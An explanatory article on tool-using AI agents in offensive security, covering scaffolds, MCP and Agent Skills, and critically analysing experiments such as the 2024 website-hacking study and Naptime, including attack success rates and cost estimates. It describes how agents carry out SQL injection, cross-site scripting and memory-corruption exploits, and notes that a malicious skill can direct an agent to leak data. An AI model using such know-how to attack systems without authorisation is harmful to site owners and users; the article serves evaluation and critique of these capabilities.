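# Tool-using AI agents and hacking: what browser control, code execution, retrieved documents and planning each add

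## How a language model becomes an agent that can act on computers

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can describe how to break into a computer, but it cannot connect to one or test whether the description is right. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold. It consists of the tools, the written instructions (prompts), any stored memory or documents, and whatever keeps track of a plan. Inside a scaffold, the same model that answers questions in a chat window can edit files, fill in web forms and, in some cases, hack a website.

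Most people who build scaffolds want help with ordinary work such as programming. The same scaffolds suit hacking, because hacking also consists largely of trying something, reading the response and trying something else. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents as both targets and instruments of attack. According to the survey, better learning from a few examples, retrieved documents and tool use together "turned static models into long-horizon, action-taking systems" in the years after 2020.

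Researchers disagree about which part of that combination raises the risk most. Some point to the tools, some to documents that describe attacks, and some to planning. Others think the scaffold matters little compared with the ability of the model inside it. Weighing these views requires some knowledge of what each part does and when one part can replace another.

### The loop

A model's context is the text available to the model when it chooses its next action: the instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and the results so far. An earlier step affects the next choice only if some record of it is still in the context, because a model in use does not learn between steps the way a person does.

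One turn of the loop starts when the scaffold sends the context to the model. The model writes a function call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. A program outside the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the output to the context. The scaffold then sends the longer context back to the model, which either makes another call or gives a final answer.

The standard example in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* is a question about the weather in Paris. The developer's application sends the model the question and a description of a weather tool. The model outputs a request to use that tool, with Paris as the location. The application looks up the weather and sends back the temperature, 25 degrees, which the model puts into a sentence.

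The application's own code does the lookup. The model only writes a request, which the application can refuse, alter or show to a person for approval first. Whoever writes the scaffold also decides how much each tool can do. A weather function can only fetch the weather, while a function that runs any text as an operating system command can do nearly anything its user account can. The model receives both in the same form, as a name, a description and some blanks to fill in.

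Tool descriptions take up limited space in the model's context even when the model doesn't use the tools. OpenAI therefore advises developers to start with fewer than 20 functions and let newer models search for the rest as needed.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) is a set of test environments in which a model writes code, sees what the code does and tries again. The paper describes this loop mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices with incomplete information. At step *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, such as the contents of every file on a computer. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ, such as running a command, which moves the environment to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ and gives the agent an observation *o*ₜ₊₁, such as the command's output. This repeats until the agent takes a "submit" action. A scoring rule then gives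 the attempt a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the agent completed the task.

"Partially observable" means that the agent sees only an observation, never the whole state. For example, a command that lists one folder doesn't show what is in another. The agent therefore has to use some of its actions to look around, which a model that writes a single answer can't do.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the loop improved models' performance. On 1,034 questions about databases, GPT-4 answered 9.1% correctly with one attempt and no feedback, and 73.7% when it had up to ten turns and saw the result of each query. The same loop barely helped StarChat-16B, a small open model, which went from 8.9% to 9.7%. Gains were also smaller on tasks that involved operating-system commands, where GPT-4 went from 34.0% to 48.5%.

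The jump from 9.1% to 73.7% somewhat overstates the value of feedback. In the ten-turn setting, the environment ended the attempt as soon as an answer was correct, so the model had up to ten chances and did not need to recognise success. The one-attempt model also could not inspect the database's tables before writing its query. Not seeing the tables does not explain the whole difference, since Yang and colleagues report that models still gained a good deal from interaction when given a full description of the tables at the start.

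### Five features and a broken login form

Suppose a developer runs a practice website on a laptop, and its login form rejects every password, even correct ones. A model with no tools can list likely causes, such as a damaged user database, a bug in the password-checking code, or a form that sends the wrong data. One of these may well be right, but the model cannot check any of them.

Terminal access is permission to run text commands on a computer's operating system. It lets the agent list the website's files, read the server's code and open the log of requests to the server. The log shows that every login attempt reaches the server without a password. The server stops processing each attempt before it queries the user database, so the database is probably not the cause. The agent then uses a command to download the login page, which contains only an empty frame and a reference to a script.

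The page is empty because many websites send the browser a script that builds the visible page, and a simple download command fetches the script without running it. Browser control, or operating a web browser through software, solves this. The browser loads the page, runs its scripts and produces the form, and the agent can then type into the boxes and click the button. No person needs to watch, so the browser can be "headless", meaning it runs without a window on the screen. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) used one in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*. On the practice website, the agent tries to log in with a test account, sees the login fail and inspects the form. The login fails because the form sends the password under one field name and the server's code looks for another.

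A code interpreter is a tool that runs programs the model writes, usually in Python. It adds exact calculation and efficient repetition. Language models can lose count over a long list, and generating text is an inefficient way to do mechanical work. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of sorting a list, which takes far more computation by generating text than by running a sorting algorithm. Here the agent writes a short program that goes through several thousand log entries and finds that all the failures came after the day the developer updated the software component that draws the form.

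So the update probably changed the field name. The model may have no information about that update, particularly if it came out after the model was trained. Retrieval fills such gaps by finding relevant text in a store of documents and placing it in the context. A common method cuts the documents into passages and uses a second, smaller model to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way, compares its list with the stored ones and copies the closest passages into the context. Other systems match keywords, and many combine both methods.

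Retrieval changes the text in the model's context but not the model. If a retrieved passage drops out of the context, the model loses the information in it. The search also returns text that resembles the question, which may not answer it. On the practice website, the agent's search succeeds in finding the component's release notes, which mention the new field name. One line of the server's code needs to change.

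Planning is any mechanism for setting subgoals, tracking progress and deciding when to change course. Fang and colleagues point out that it can be as simple as feeding each tool's output back to the model, in which case it is hardly separate from the loop. In more elaborate versions, the model writes a list of steps before it starts, or a second model call reviews progress. A related service stores the task's history and selects what to send back to the model on each turn. For the login form, the plan might be a short note in the context: database ruled out, field names differ, change the server's code, then log in through the browser to confirm. Without the note, an agent forty steps in, with its context full of log entries, could easily go back to suspecting the database.

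Yang and colleagues saw similar problems in InterCode. As the history grew, models repeated earlier actions, overlooked recent results and persisted with approaches that weren't working. Telling a model to plan did not reliably help. GPT-3.5 solved 47.3% of the database questions when it just kept trying, 49.1% when it first wrote a plan and followed it, and 58.7% with ReAct, a method in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action. On the operating-system tasks the order reversed, with 46.5% for repeated attempts, 28.0% for the fixed plan and 20.5% for ReAct. Part of the reversal comes from the stopping rules. The model that kept trying stopped only when the environment registered a correct answer or its turns ran out, while the planning methods left the model to judge when it had finished.

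The five features overlap a good deal. A terminal can download web pages and, if Python is installed, run Python programs. A Python program can issue operating-system commands and, with the right library, control a browser. An agent with a terminal can write its plan to a file, and if it also has an internet connection, it can look up documents, which makes a retrieval system partly redundant. A capable model may remember enough from training that it doesn't need to look anything up. The browser is harder to replace on pages that depend on scripts, but an agent can sometimes read the script and work out what the page would have sent.

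Overlap between tools makes it hard to tell which feature matters most. Removing the code interpreter may change nothing if the agent can still run code in a terminal, but that result wouldn't show that running code is unimportant.

### From ReAct to Agent Skills

The interfaces between models and tools have changed quickly, and some of the most cited hacking experiments used interfaces that no longer exist. ReAct, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, was a way of writing prompts. The model wrote a thought and then an action in plain text, and a program extracted the action, carried it out and pasted the resulting observation back into the prompt. A small error in the model's wording could stop the program from parsing the action.

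In June 2023 OpenAI built the same exchange into its models. Developers could describe functions in a fixed format, and the model would reply in that format to call one. In *OpenAI*, a blog post from the day of the release, Simon Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". Function calling is still the basic mechanism, and it can still include something like ReAct's written thoughts. For models that reason before they answer, OpenAI tells developers to send the reasoning back to the model with the tool's output.

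The Assistants API, which OpenAI released in late 2023, handled more of the scaffold. (An API is an interface through which one program uses another.) It stored a conversation's messages on OpenAI's servers in a "thread", processed them in "runs", and included a code interpreter. Developers could build a working agent without writing their own code to store the conversation. Fang and colleagues built their website-hacking agent on it. In *Assistants API beta deprecation* (2025), OpenAI described the API as its "early take" on agents, from before reasoning models, and gave a year's notice that it would shut it down.

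OpenAI's Assistants API shut down on August 26, 2026. Its replacement, the Responses API, can also store a conversation, but it includes tool calls and their outputs as well as messages. According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the developer's own code now handles the tool loop, the retries and the trimming of old history. The platform used to do this work out of sight. It now happens in the scaffold, where researchers can vary it. But nobody can rerun the early experiments on the service they used.

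Even with function calling, developers had to write a separate connection between each application and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a shared format for those connections, so a tool built once works with any application that follows it. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up to hold open standards for agents. The current version dates from July 28, 2026. In the announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits. This figure is a poor measure of the number of people using them, since automated systems download the same package repeatedly, but it does indicate how common tool connections have become. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP tool servers in the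 company's own directory.

The main change in the July version of the Model Context Protocol is that it no longer keeps a session, so each request carries everything the server needs to handle it. If a tool needs to keep information between calls, it gives the model a reference, which the model passes back in the next call. The protocol's team found this more reliable than hidden session data, because the reference is visible to the model, which can pass it from one tool to another. Each request's header also includes the tool's name, so a checkpoint between agent and tool can allow or block a call without reading the rest of the message.

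Agent Skills, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, are folders that each contain a file of instructions and can also include scripts and reference documents. The project's introduction, Agent Skills, describes three stages of loading. At the start, the agent sees only each skill's name and short description. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the agent reads the full instructions into its context. It then follows them, opening other files or running the bundled scripts as needed. The model therefore chooses what to load from a list of descriptions instead of searching over numbered passages.

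Anthropic made the Agent Skills format an open standard in December 2025. Simon Willison, in *Agent Skills*, found the specification "deliciously tiny" and rather loosely written, and guessed that it would end up with the same foundation as MCP. That foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), announced on October 22 that it had taken in Agent Skills, along with Open Responses, an open specification that follows the design of OpenAI's Responses API.

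Skills make it harder to separate supplying knowledge from supplying tools, because one folder can hold both an explanation of a method and a program that performs it. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct an agent to leak data or take actions its user never intended, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources.

### The vocabulary of attacks and tests

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do what its owner did not mean to allow. An exploit is the input, program or series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into something like a login form, and the website mistakenly passes it to its database as part of a command in SQL, the language programs use to query many databases. This can expose or alter the data. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that other people trust,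 and their browsers run it.

The agent that repaired the login form already had the means to look for both, since it could load the page, submit text, read the response and adjust. The repair differs from an attack in its goal, the knowledge of what to try, and whether the owner gave permission.

A penetration test has that permission because it is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. In capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, the solver must obtain a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. These tasks suit experiments on agents because a program can check the answer. Yang and colleagues adapted some from picoCTF, a collection of security puzzles, and gave the agent an instruction, the relevant files and a flag to find. However, the solver of a CTF task knows that a flaw exists, while someone testing a real system does not. Cyber ranges, which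 are simulated computer networks built for attack and defence exercises, come closer to real conditions.

A disclosed flaw in widely used software usually receives an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE description identifies the affected software and outlines the flaw. A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that has been disclosed but remains unpatched on some systems. An agent that attacks one with the CVE description in its context starts with a large hint. An agent attacking a zero-day vulnerability has no such hint, because the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw or has had no time to fix it.

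To measure what one component contributes, researchers run an ablation, an experiment that removes or adds that component and holds the rest fixed. Ablations can overstate contributions when an agent needs several components at once. If an agent solves 70% of its tasks, but only 10% when it loses either its documents or its planner, each removal lowers the score by 60 points. These effects can't be added, because they would total 120 points out of 70, and they give no grounds for ranking one component above the other. Ablations can also understate contributions when components overlap, since removing either of two substitutes barely lowers the score and makes both look useless. A result also holds only for the model tested, as the contrast between GPT-4 and StarChat in the same loop shows.

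Agents do not behave identically each time they run, so experimenters often give them several attempts. Pass at *k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If an agent has probability *p* of solving a given task on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. An agent that succeeds on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten.

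The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success. An agent that carries notes from one attempt to the next breaks this assumption, and the notes usually make later attempts more likely to succeed. The formula also gives wrong results when applied to an average over many tasks. For example, an agent that always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other has an average success rate of 50%. The formula predicts 97% at five attempts, but the agent's real pass at 5 is 50%, because more attempts don't help with the second task.

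Fang and colleagues chose pass at 5 as their main measure, reasoning that an attacker needs to succeed only once. That is fair for a target that allows repeated attempts. But a live website may lock the account or alert its owner after the first few failures, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

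## The 2024 website-hacking experiment and what it tested

In February 2024, Fang and four colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported that GPT-4, running as an agent, could break into websites without human help. They had given it every feature from the login-form example: a browser, a terminal, a Python interpreter, documents and planning. Their experiment is therefore a natural source of evidence about which feature matters. The scores are out of date, since GPT-4 is far behind today's models and OpenAI has shut down the service the agent ran on. The design is still worth examining because the researchers varied fewer features than their conclusions suggest.

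### The agent and its targets

The agent could consult six unedited documents that the researchers found on the public web. One covered web hacking in general, two covered SQL injection, two covered cross-site scripting, and one covered server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The researchers made sure that none of the documents explained how to hack the specific test sites.

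The agent used OpenAI's Assistants API for planning. A detailed prompt instructed the model to follow promising leads to the end and to try something else after a failure. The researchers reported that the whole scaffold could fit in 85 lines of code.

The researchers tested the agent on 15 vulnerabilities in websites they had built. Each site had a working front end, server and database, but ran in a sandbox, isolated from real systems. The researchers rated four of the vulnerabilities easy, six medium and five hard, and set a goal for each, such as stealing private user information. They did not tell the agent which kind of vulnerability to look for. The agent got five attempts at each task, and each attempt could last up to ten minutes, the longest that OpenAI's service allowed.

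GPT-3.5 and eight open models, whose weights anyone can download, faced the same 15 tasks.

### Eleven tasks out of fifteen

GPT-4 reached the goal at least once in five attempts on 11 of the 15 tasks (a pass at 5 of 73.3%). It succeeded in 32 of its 75 attempts (42.7%). GPT-3.5 solved one of the 15 tasks (6.7%), a simple SQL injection, and the open models solved none.

Even specialists have mixed up GPT-4's two figures. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *LLMs as Hackers*, describe 42.7% as the share of vulnerabilities that the agent exploited, when it is the share of attempts that succeeded. Nor does either figure follow from the other. If every attempt had an equal and independent 42.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five would be

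1 − (1 − 0.427)^5 ≈ 0.94

At that rate the agent would have solved about 14 tasks. It solved 11 because its successes were bunched together: it never failed on two of the tasks and never succeeded on four. Adding up the results for each task, by the researchers' own difficulty ratings, gives this picture:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 4 | 17 of 20 (85%) |
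| Medium | 6 | 5 | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Hard | 5 | 2 | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| All | 15 | 11 | 32 of 75 (42.7%) |

GPT-4 succeeded only once in five attempts on three of the 11 tasks it solved. If those three attempts had failed, the reported success rate would have been 53%. GPT-4 may also have been able to solve some of the four unsolved tasks, since an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

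### What the ablation removed

To find out what made the agent work, Fang and colleagues ran GPT-4 under four conditions:

- with the documents and the detailed prompt
- with the detailed prompt but no documents
- with the documents but a less detailed prompt
- with neither the documents nor the detailed prompt

The tools and the Assistants API stayed in place throughout.

Removing the documents lowered the scores more than removing the detail from the prompt did. With either one removed, the agent solved no hard tasks and few medium ones. Happe and colleagues read the published chart as showing that either removal roughly halved the success rate. With both removed, GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-3.5. The paper's introduction gives the reduced score as 13%, which at pass at 5 means two tasks out of 15.

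The fall from 11 tasks to two is unlikely to be luck, though the result on the hard tasks could be. The full agent had solved only two hard tasks, each in one of five attempts. If its true chance of solving each was 20% per attempt, the full agent would fail both about 11% of the time if the experiment were repeated.

The documents clearly helped GPT-4, but it is less clear whether they supplied facts it lacked or prompted it to use what it had already learned in training. Fang and colleagues suggest that reading documents can encourage an agent to focus on relevant topics. They also suspect that GPT-4's training data contained many examples of simple SQL injection, which would explain its perfect score on that task. Five of the tasks it solved involved types of attack that had no dedicated document, including password guessing and uploading a disguised file. For these, GPT-4 relied heavily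 on either the one general document or its training. Nobody outside the group can check which, because the researchers did not name the documents. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, report in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that a different agent scored lower when they removed its documents.

The prompt also overlaps with planning, because its detailed version told the model when to persist and when to change course. Some of the benefit attributed to the prompt in the ablation could therefore equally count as a benefit of planning.

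Fang and colleagues never tested the agent without its browser, terminal, Python interpreter or Assistants API. They reasoned that an agent needs function calling and context management to interact with a website at all. An agent with no tools would score zero, but it doesn't need every tool. A terminal can do much of what the browser and the interpreter do, and a simple loop that pasted each result back into the context could have replaced the Assistants API. Removing any one of the four might have eliminated most of the agent's score or left it unchanged.

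The paper concludes that "all components are necessary for high performance", but the ablation supports this only for the documents and the detailed prompt, with one model on one set of tasks. It didn't measure what the browser, terminal or interpreter contributed, so it can't show how any of them compares with the documents.

### Knowing about a flaw and exploiting it

The number of function calls the agent made gives some indirect evidence about the tools. Across the 11 tasks it solved, the average for a successful attack ranged from 5 to 48 calls. One medium-rated SQL injection averaged 44.3 calls, and the researchers counted 38 even after leaving out the dead ends. The agent had to work out the structure of the site's database before it could extract anything, and later queries depended on earlier answers. It had to get those answers from the site itself, because a general document on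 SQL injection can explain only the method.

The paper doesn't break down its call counts by tool, so forty calls to the browser look the same as forty calls to the terminal.

OpenChat 3.5, the most capable open model in the test despite having only 7 billion parameters, often chose the right attack but never completed one. It used its tools properly and attempted the right kind of attack in 19 of its 75 attempts (25.3%), and those 19 were spread over six tasks. On the file-upload task it chose the right attack four times out of five, while GPT-4 completed that attack only twice. Fang and colleagues attribute OpenChat's failure to complete attacks to its not using the website's responses.

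The paper's 25.3% "detection rate" for OpenChat is better read as an upper limit on how often the model recognised a flaw. A model that starts every attempt with SQL injection, the most familiar web attack, will score 100% on the simple SQL injection task without noticing anything about the site. OpenChat did score 100% on that task.

Many of the other open models failed at an earlier stage because they couldn't use the tools correctly. These included a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as OpenChat. Fang and colleagues call the pattern across models a "scaling law", meaning that ability rises predictably with size. Only two of the ten models scored above zero, which is weak evidence for a law, and OpenChat got further than much larger open models, which counts against a simple link with size.

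GPT-4 and the open models also had different setups, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the model. All ten models ran in LangChain, a general-purpose agent framework, but the two GPT models also had OpenAI's Assistants API, with its function calling, while the open models ran on another company's service. Some of the open models' trouble with tools may have come from that difference. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 better isolates the effect of the model because both used OpenAI's service, and the gap is still large. GPT-4 succeeded at 11 tasks and GPT-3.5 at one.

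GPT-4 had trouble deciding what to do next. It solved one of the cross-site scripting tasks only once, because if it didn't start with the right attack, it never tried it later. Fang and colleagues thought that giving it a list of attacks to try would help. Since the agent carried out the attack once, its failures on the other attempts look like failures of planning rather than an inability to perform the attack.

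### Fifty real websites

The researchers also tested the agent on about 50 live websites. They excluded sites that had no interactive parts or were built from secure templates, and they looked for older sites, which they expected to be unmaintained. The agent found one cross-site scripting flaw. The affected site recorded no personal information, so the researchers saw no concrete harm from the flaw. They looked for a way to contact the site's creator but found none, and they did not name the site.

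The agent found a flaw in only one of the 50 sites, which is disappointing given that it solved 11 of 15 tasks in the sandbox and the researchers had picked sites that seemed likely to be vulnerable. Its success rate is unknown, though, because nobody knows how many of the sites had a flaw to find. The agent may have found the only vulnerable site, or it may have found one of thirty. Testing the same sites with a human tester or an ordinary scanner would have helped estimate how many were vulnerable, but the paper reports no such test.

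The trial shows that the agent could find a flaw on a site that the agent's developers had not built for it, but it does not support the paper's concluding claim that these results are "the first examples of concrete harm from frontier models".

### Ten dollars against eighty

Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful attack cost $9.81 with the agent and about $80 with a human analyst. For the agent, they averaged the fees for five runs, which came to $4.19 a run, and divided by the success rate:

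$4.189 ÷ 0.427 ≈ $9.81

This is the average cost of a successful hack, including the cost of failed attempts. The paper's introduction calls it the cost of attempting a hack, but an attempt costs $4.19.

The researchers also estimated the cost of having a human analyst check a site. They had done several of the hacks by hand, and guessed that checking for one particular flaw takes about 20 minutes. They assumed five such checks and a salary of $100,000 a year, or roughly $50 an hour, which gives $83, and rounded that to $80.

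The $9.81 is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. If every run costs the same, a success comes to about $5 on the easy tasks and about $52 on the hard ones. The four unsolved tasks have no cost per success, because the agent might have kept spending without ever solving them. The human figure doesn't account for failure, because it assumes that the analyst succeeds within five checks. Neither figure includes the time to build the agent or to confirm that an attack worked.

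The estimate also assumes that the site has a flaw. A single run on each of 50 live sites would cost about $210 at the same fees, and the researchers' trial found one flaw, which had no value to a thief. Fang and colleagues call their numbers rough and only meant to give a sense of scale. They also note that agents can run in parallel and that model prices keep falling, both of which favour the agent.

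### Missing baselines and missing details

The cost estimate compares the agent with a person, but attackers already had a cheaper option in automated scanners. The security researcher Rohlf (2024) made this a main complaint in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, published within two weeks of the paper. Scanners have long found and exploited the same classes of flaw by trying many inputs, and guessing passwords takes no intelligence if the attacker has a good list. Without a scanner's score on the same 15 tasks, as Rohlf argued, nobody can tell whether the agent gave an attacker anything new.

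Rohlf thought the agent's call counts were similar to or slightly lower than what a traditional tool would need. That comparison is valid only if each function call is one request to the website, but a call that runs a Python program can send hundreds of requests, and a call that reads a document sends none.

Rohlf didn't run a scanner on the tasks either, and couldn't have without access to the sites. Zhu and colleagues later tested two scanners on 14 vulnerabilities in real software, and neither exploited any. A scanner might still have done well on the simpler sites in the 2024 experiment. Daniel Kang, the professor who led the work, made a fairly modest claim for GPT-4 that spring, telling a reporter that it "doesn't unlock new capabilities an expert human couldn't do" (quoted in Adams, 2024, *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*).

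Rohlf also objected that the paper gives almost no details about the target sites, such as their complexity, programming language or configuration. The difficulty ratings are the researchers' own. In one successful attack, the agent read "the source code" to work out how the site queried its database. The paper doesn't make clear whether this was code that the site sends to every visitor or the server's private code, which would have given the agent help that most attackers lack. Zhu and colleagues describe the 2024 targets as mock "capture-the-flag" style websites, which fits a test where every site has a flaw for the agent to find.

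Later tests define their tasks more carefully. *CVE-Bench* (2025) hosts real web applications with known flaws and uses a standard set of attacks to judge success. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, which covers models from the second half of 2025, an experienced penetration tester solved every challenge before the models tried it.

The sample was also small. If the 15 tasks were a random draw from a larger population of flaws, a 95% confidence interval around 73.3% would run from about 48% to 89%. They weren't a random draw, so the real uncertainty about other websites is greater. But samples of this size were normal for the field. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 18 test set-ups and found a median of 15 tasks and five runs, the same numbers that Fang and colleagues used. The 2024 experiment tested ten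 models, more than most studies did.

The same review rates the paper's documentation of its tasks as "coarse" because it lists classes of attack but not the specific flaws. Happe and colleagues, who built their own hacking agent for Linux systems and published its code, found that the missing details prevented a comparison with earlier work. The secrecy particularly weakens the ablation, because readers can't see how the detailed prompt differed from the plainer one or judge whether the documents nearly gave away the answers.

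Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt, the documents and the detailed steps because criminals could use them, but offered the specifics to other researchers on request. They cite a custom in computer security of describing a method in general terms without releasing working code, so that defenders have time to respond. They also told OpenAI, whose service had done nothing to block the attacks, about their findings before publication. For the group's next study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI asked them not to release the prompts.

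Rohlf found this reasoning strange, since the attacks were old and security researchers generally discuss such attacks openly. The objection is strongest for the target websites, because describing the 15 practice sites would have put hardly anyone at risk and would have answered most of the questions about difficulty. Withholding the prompt is easier to justify, because the ablation indicates that the prompt made the agent considerably more effective.

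## The case that tools and their feedback matter most

Fang and colleagues never removed a tool from their agent, so the evidence on tools has to come from other experiments. The argument for tools is that they let a model try a guess, read the error and correct the guess, while a model that can't run anything has to get every detail of an attack right without testing it.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack depends on *n* details, such as the name of a database table or the length of an input, and the model guesses each one correctly with probability *p*. Without feedback, its chance of getting them all right is *p*^*n*. If a tool shows whether each detail is right, and the model can try each one up to *m* times, the chance rises to

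(1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*)^*n*

If an attack depends on ten details and an agent has even odds of guessing each one, a blind guess at all ten succeeds 0.1% of the time. If the agent can test each detail separately, with up to five tries at each, its chance of success rises to 73%, using at most fifty tries. If it instead made fifty guesses at the whole attack and learned only whether each passed or failed, its chance of success would be about 5%.

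The calculation assumes that the model can check details one at a time and that its repeated guesses are independent. These assumptions often fail on real targets. For example, a website that returns the same error page for every failure gives an agent very little information about which detail was wrong.

Experiments on feedback mostly support the argument. On InterCode's database questions, for example, GPT-4 did far better once it could see its results. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which tests agents on repairing flaws, reports that feedback raised one agent's successful repairs from 32 to 87. Removing information about the vulnerability reduced successful repairs by at most 23. Each figure is among the largest from several models and agents, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison of feedback with knowledge.

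*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) studied 200 attempts by agents to find inputs that crash real programs. In 38 of these, there was no sign that the agent ever saw the result of running a candidate input, and all 38 failed. The failures are unsurprising, because an agent that never tests an input has little chance of finding one that crashes the program. But these attempts do show that agents with working tools often don't use them to check their guesses.

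### What each tool reports back

A terminal returns whatever a command prints, including error messages. The agent can use this output to correct mistakes about its environment, such as which files exist, which programs are installed and whether a server responds. Many scaffolds run each command separately and wait for it to finish, which is awkward for programs that expect further input, such as a remote login. A persistent terminal, or pseudoterminal, keeps such a program open between turns.

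A Python interpreter returns exact values, which removes errors in arithmetic and counting. When a program fails, the interpreter usually returns the line where it failed. It also lets an agent compare hundreds of responses in one turn, whereas reading them one by one would fill its context.

A browser returns the page after its scripts have run, so an agent testing for cross-site scripting can check whether the attacker's script ran. Downloading the page through a terminal shows only that the script is there.

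Specialised security tools return information that an agent would otherwise need many steps to collect. A port scanner lists the services a machine offers to the network. A debugger pauses a running program and shows the contents of its memory, so the agent can see why an input didn't have the expected effect. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into something like source code.

These tools also create new ways to fail. The agent in *PenForge* (2026) exploited 12 of 40 vulnerabilities in real web applications within five attempts. In the other cases, it failed mainly because it picked the wrong tool or used the right one with the wrong settings. *APT-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that uses Metasploit, a large collection of ready-made exploits. In tests of the agent's components, 16 of the 53 Metasploit modules the model tried to run did not exist.

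APT-Agent has a component that corrects failed calls, and it rescued ten of those 16. Without the component, the agent succeeded in 50 of 70 runs instead of 59. This comparison isolates the contribution of feedback more cleanly than most measurements do, because the agent kept its tools and lost only the means of correcting its mistakes.

### Naptime's gains, taken apart

The best-known evidence for tools is Naptime, a system from Glazunov and Brand (2024) at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. They tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta that includes memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Scores rose from 5% to 100% on the "buffer overflow" tests and from 24% to 76% on the "advanced memory corruption" tests.

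Meta's original tests gave the model the source code of a small program and asked for one input that would break it. The model had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Naptime gave it up to 16 steps and four tools:

- a code browser for looking up functions and where the program uses them
- a Python interpreter
- a debugger
- a reporter, through which the agent could claim success or give up

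When the agent claimed success, the system ran the program to check.

Glazunov and Brand did not test the tools separately, so nobody can tell from Naptime whether the debugger mattered more than Python. Their agent also had room to reason and up to 20 attempts, which the original tests did not allow. Fortunately, they also gave the original prompt 20 attempts. For the memory-corruption tests, they repeated this with AddressSanitizer, a program that detects memory errors which might otherwise go unnoticed. This separates some of the causes. The scores for GPT-4 Turbo were:

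| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Memory corruption, with AddressSanitizer | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

Models score much higher on buffer overflow tests when they have tools, even with one attempt. Inputs of exactly the right length score higher on these tests, and a model without tools has to guess the length instead of measuring it.

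The memory-corruption result is much weaker evidence for tools. The 24% in the headline was the previous top score; GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16%. Better crash detection alone doubled that to 32%. Naptime then added only four points on a single attempt, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with it, scoring 26% instead of 28%. The benefit appeared over repeated attempts. Scores without the tools levelled off by about the twentieth attempt, but the Gemini models in Naptime kept improving.

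Glazunov and Brand also noticed that many of the memory-corruption programs had an unintended weakness that was easy to trigger. Without that weakness, the 76% fell to 55%.

Weaker models gained less. On buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% with 20 blind attempts and 21% with 20 Naptime attempts. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can reliably chain several tool calls. But the instructions were also part of the problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash first scored 26% in Naptime, then up to 72% with the same tools after they added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

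These models are long out of date, and Glazunov and Brand were cautious about the results because every test program had a flaw and the agent knew how to reach it. Google's successor system, Big Sleep, did better in late 2024, when it found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for the developers to fix it before release. Willison points out in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that language models are well suited to finding variants of known flaws. That makes Big Sleep a less clear example of the power of tools, since a known flaw is a large hint about where to look.

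### Interfaces that help one model and hinder another

A few months after Naptime, Talor Abramovich and colleagues introduced EnIGMA, an agent that could keep interactive programs such as a debugger open and send them further commands. It solved 72 of the 100 tasks in InterCode's capture-the-flag set, while GPT-4 had solved 40 with the original InterCode scaffold. The researchers attributed much of EnIGMA's success to the interactive tools.

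That credit is hard to defend on the total score alone. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, prohibited interactive tools and still solved 81 of the 85 tasks they kept from the same set, or 78 without the extra software they had installed. Their 95% isn't directly comparable with EnIGMA's 72%, because they allowed five attempts per task and had dropped 15 tasks, most of which they considered unsolvable in their setup. Their result still shows that most of these tasks didn't require an interactive debugger.

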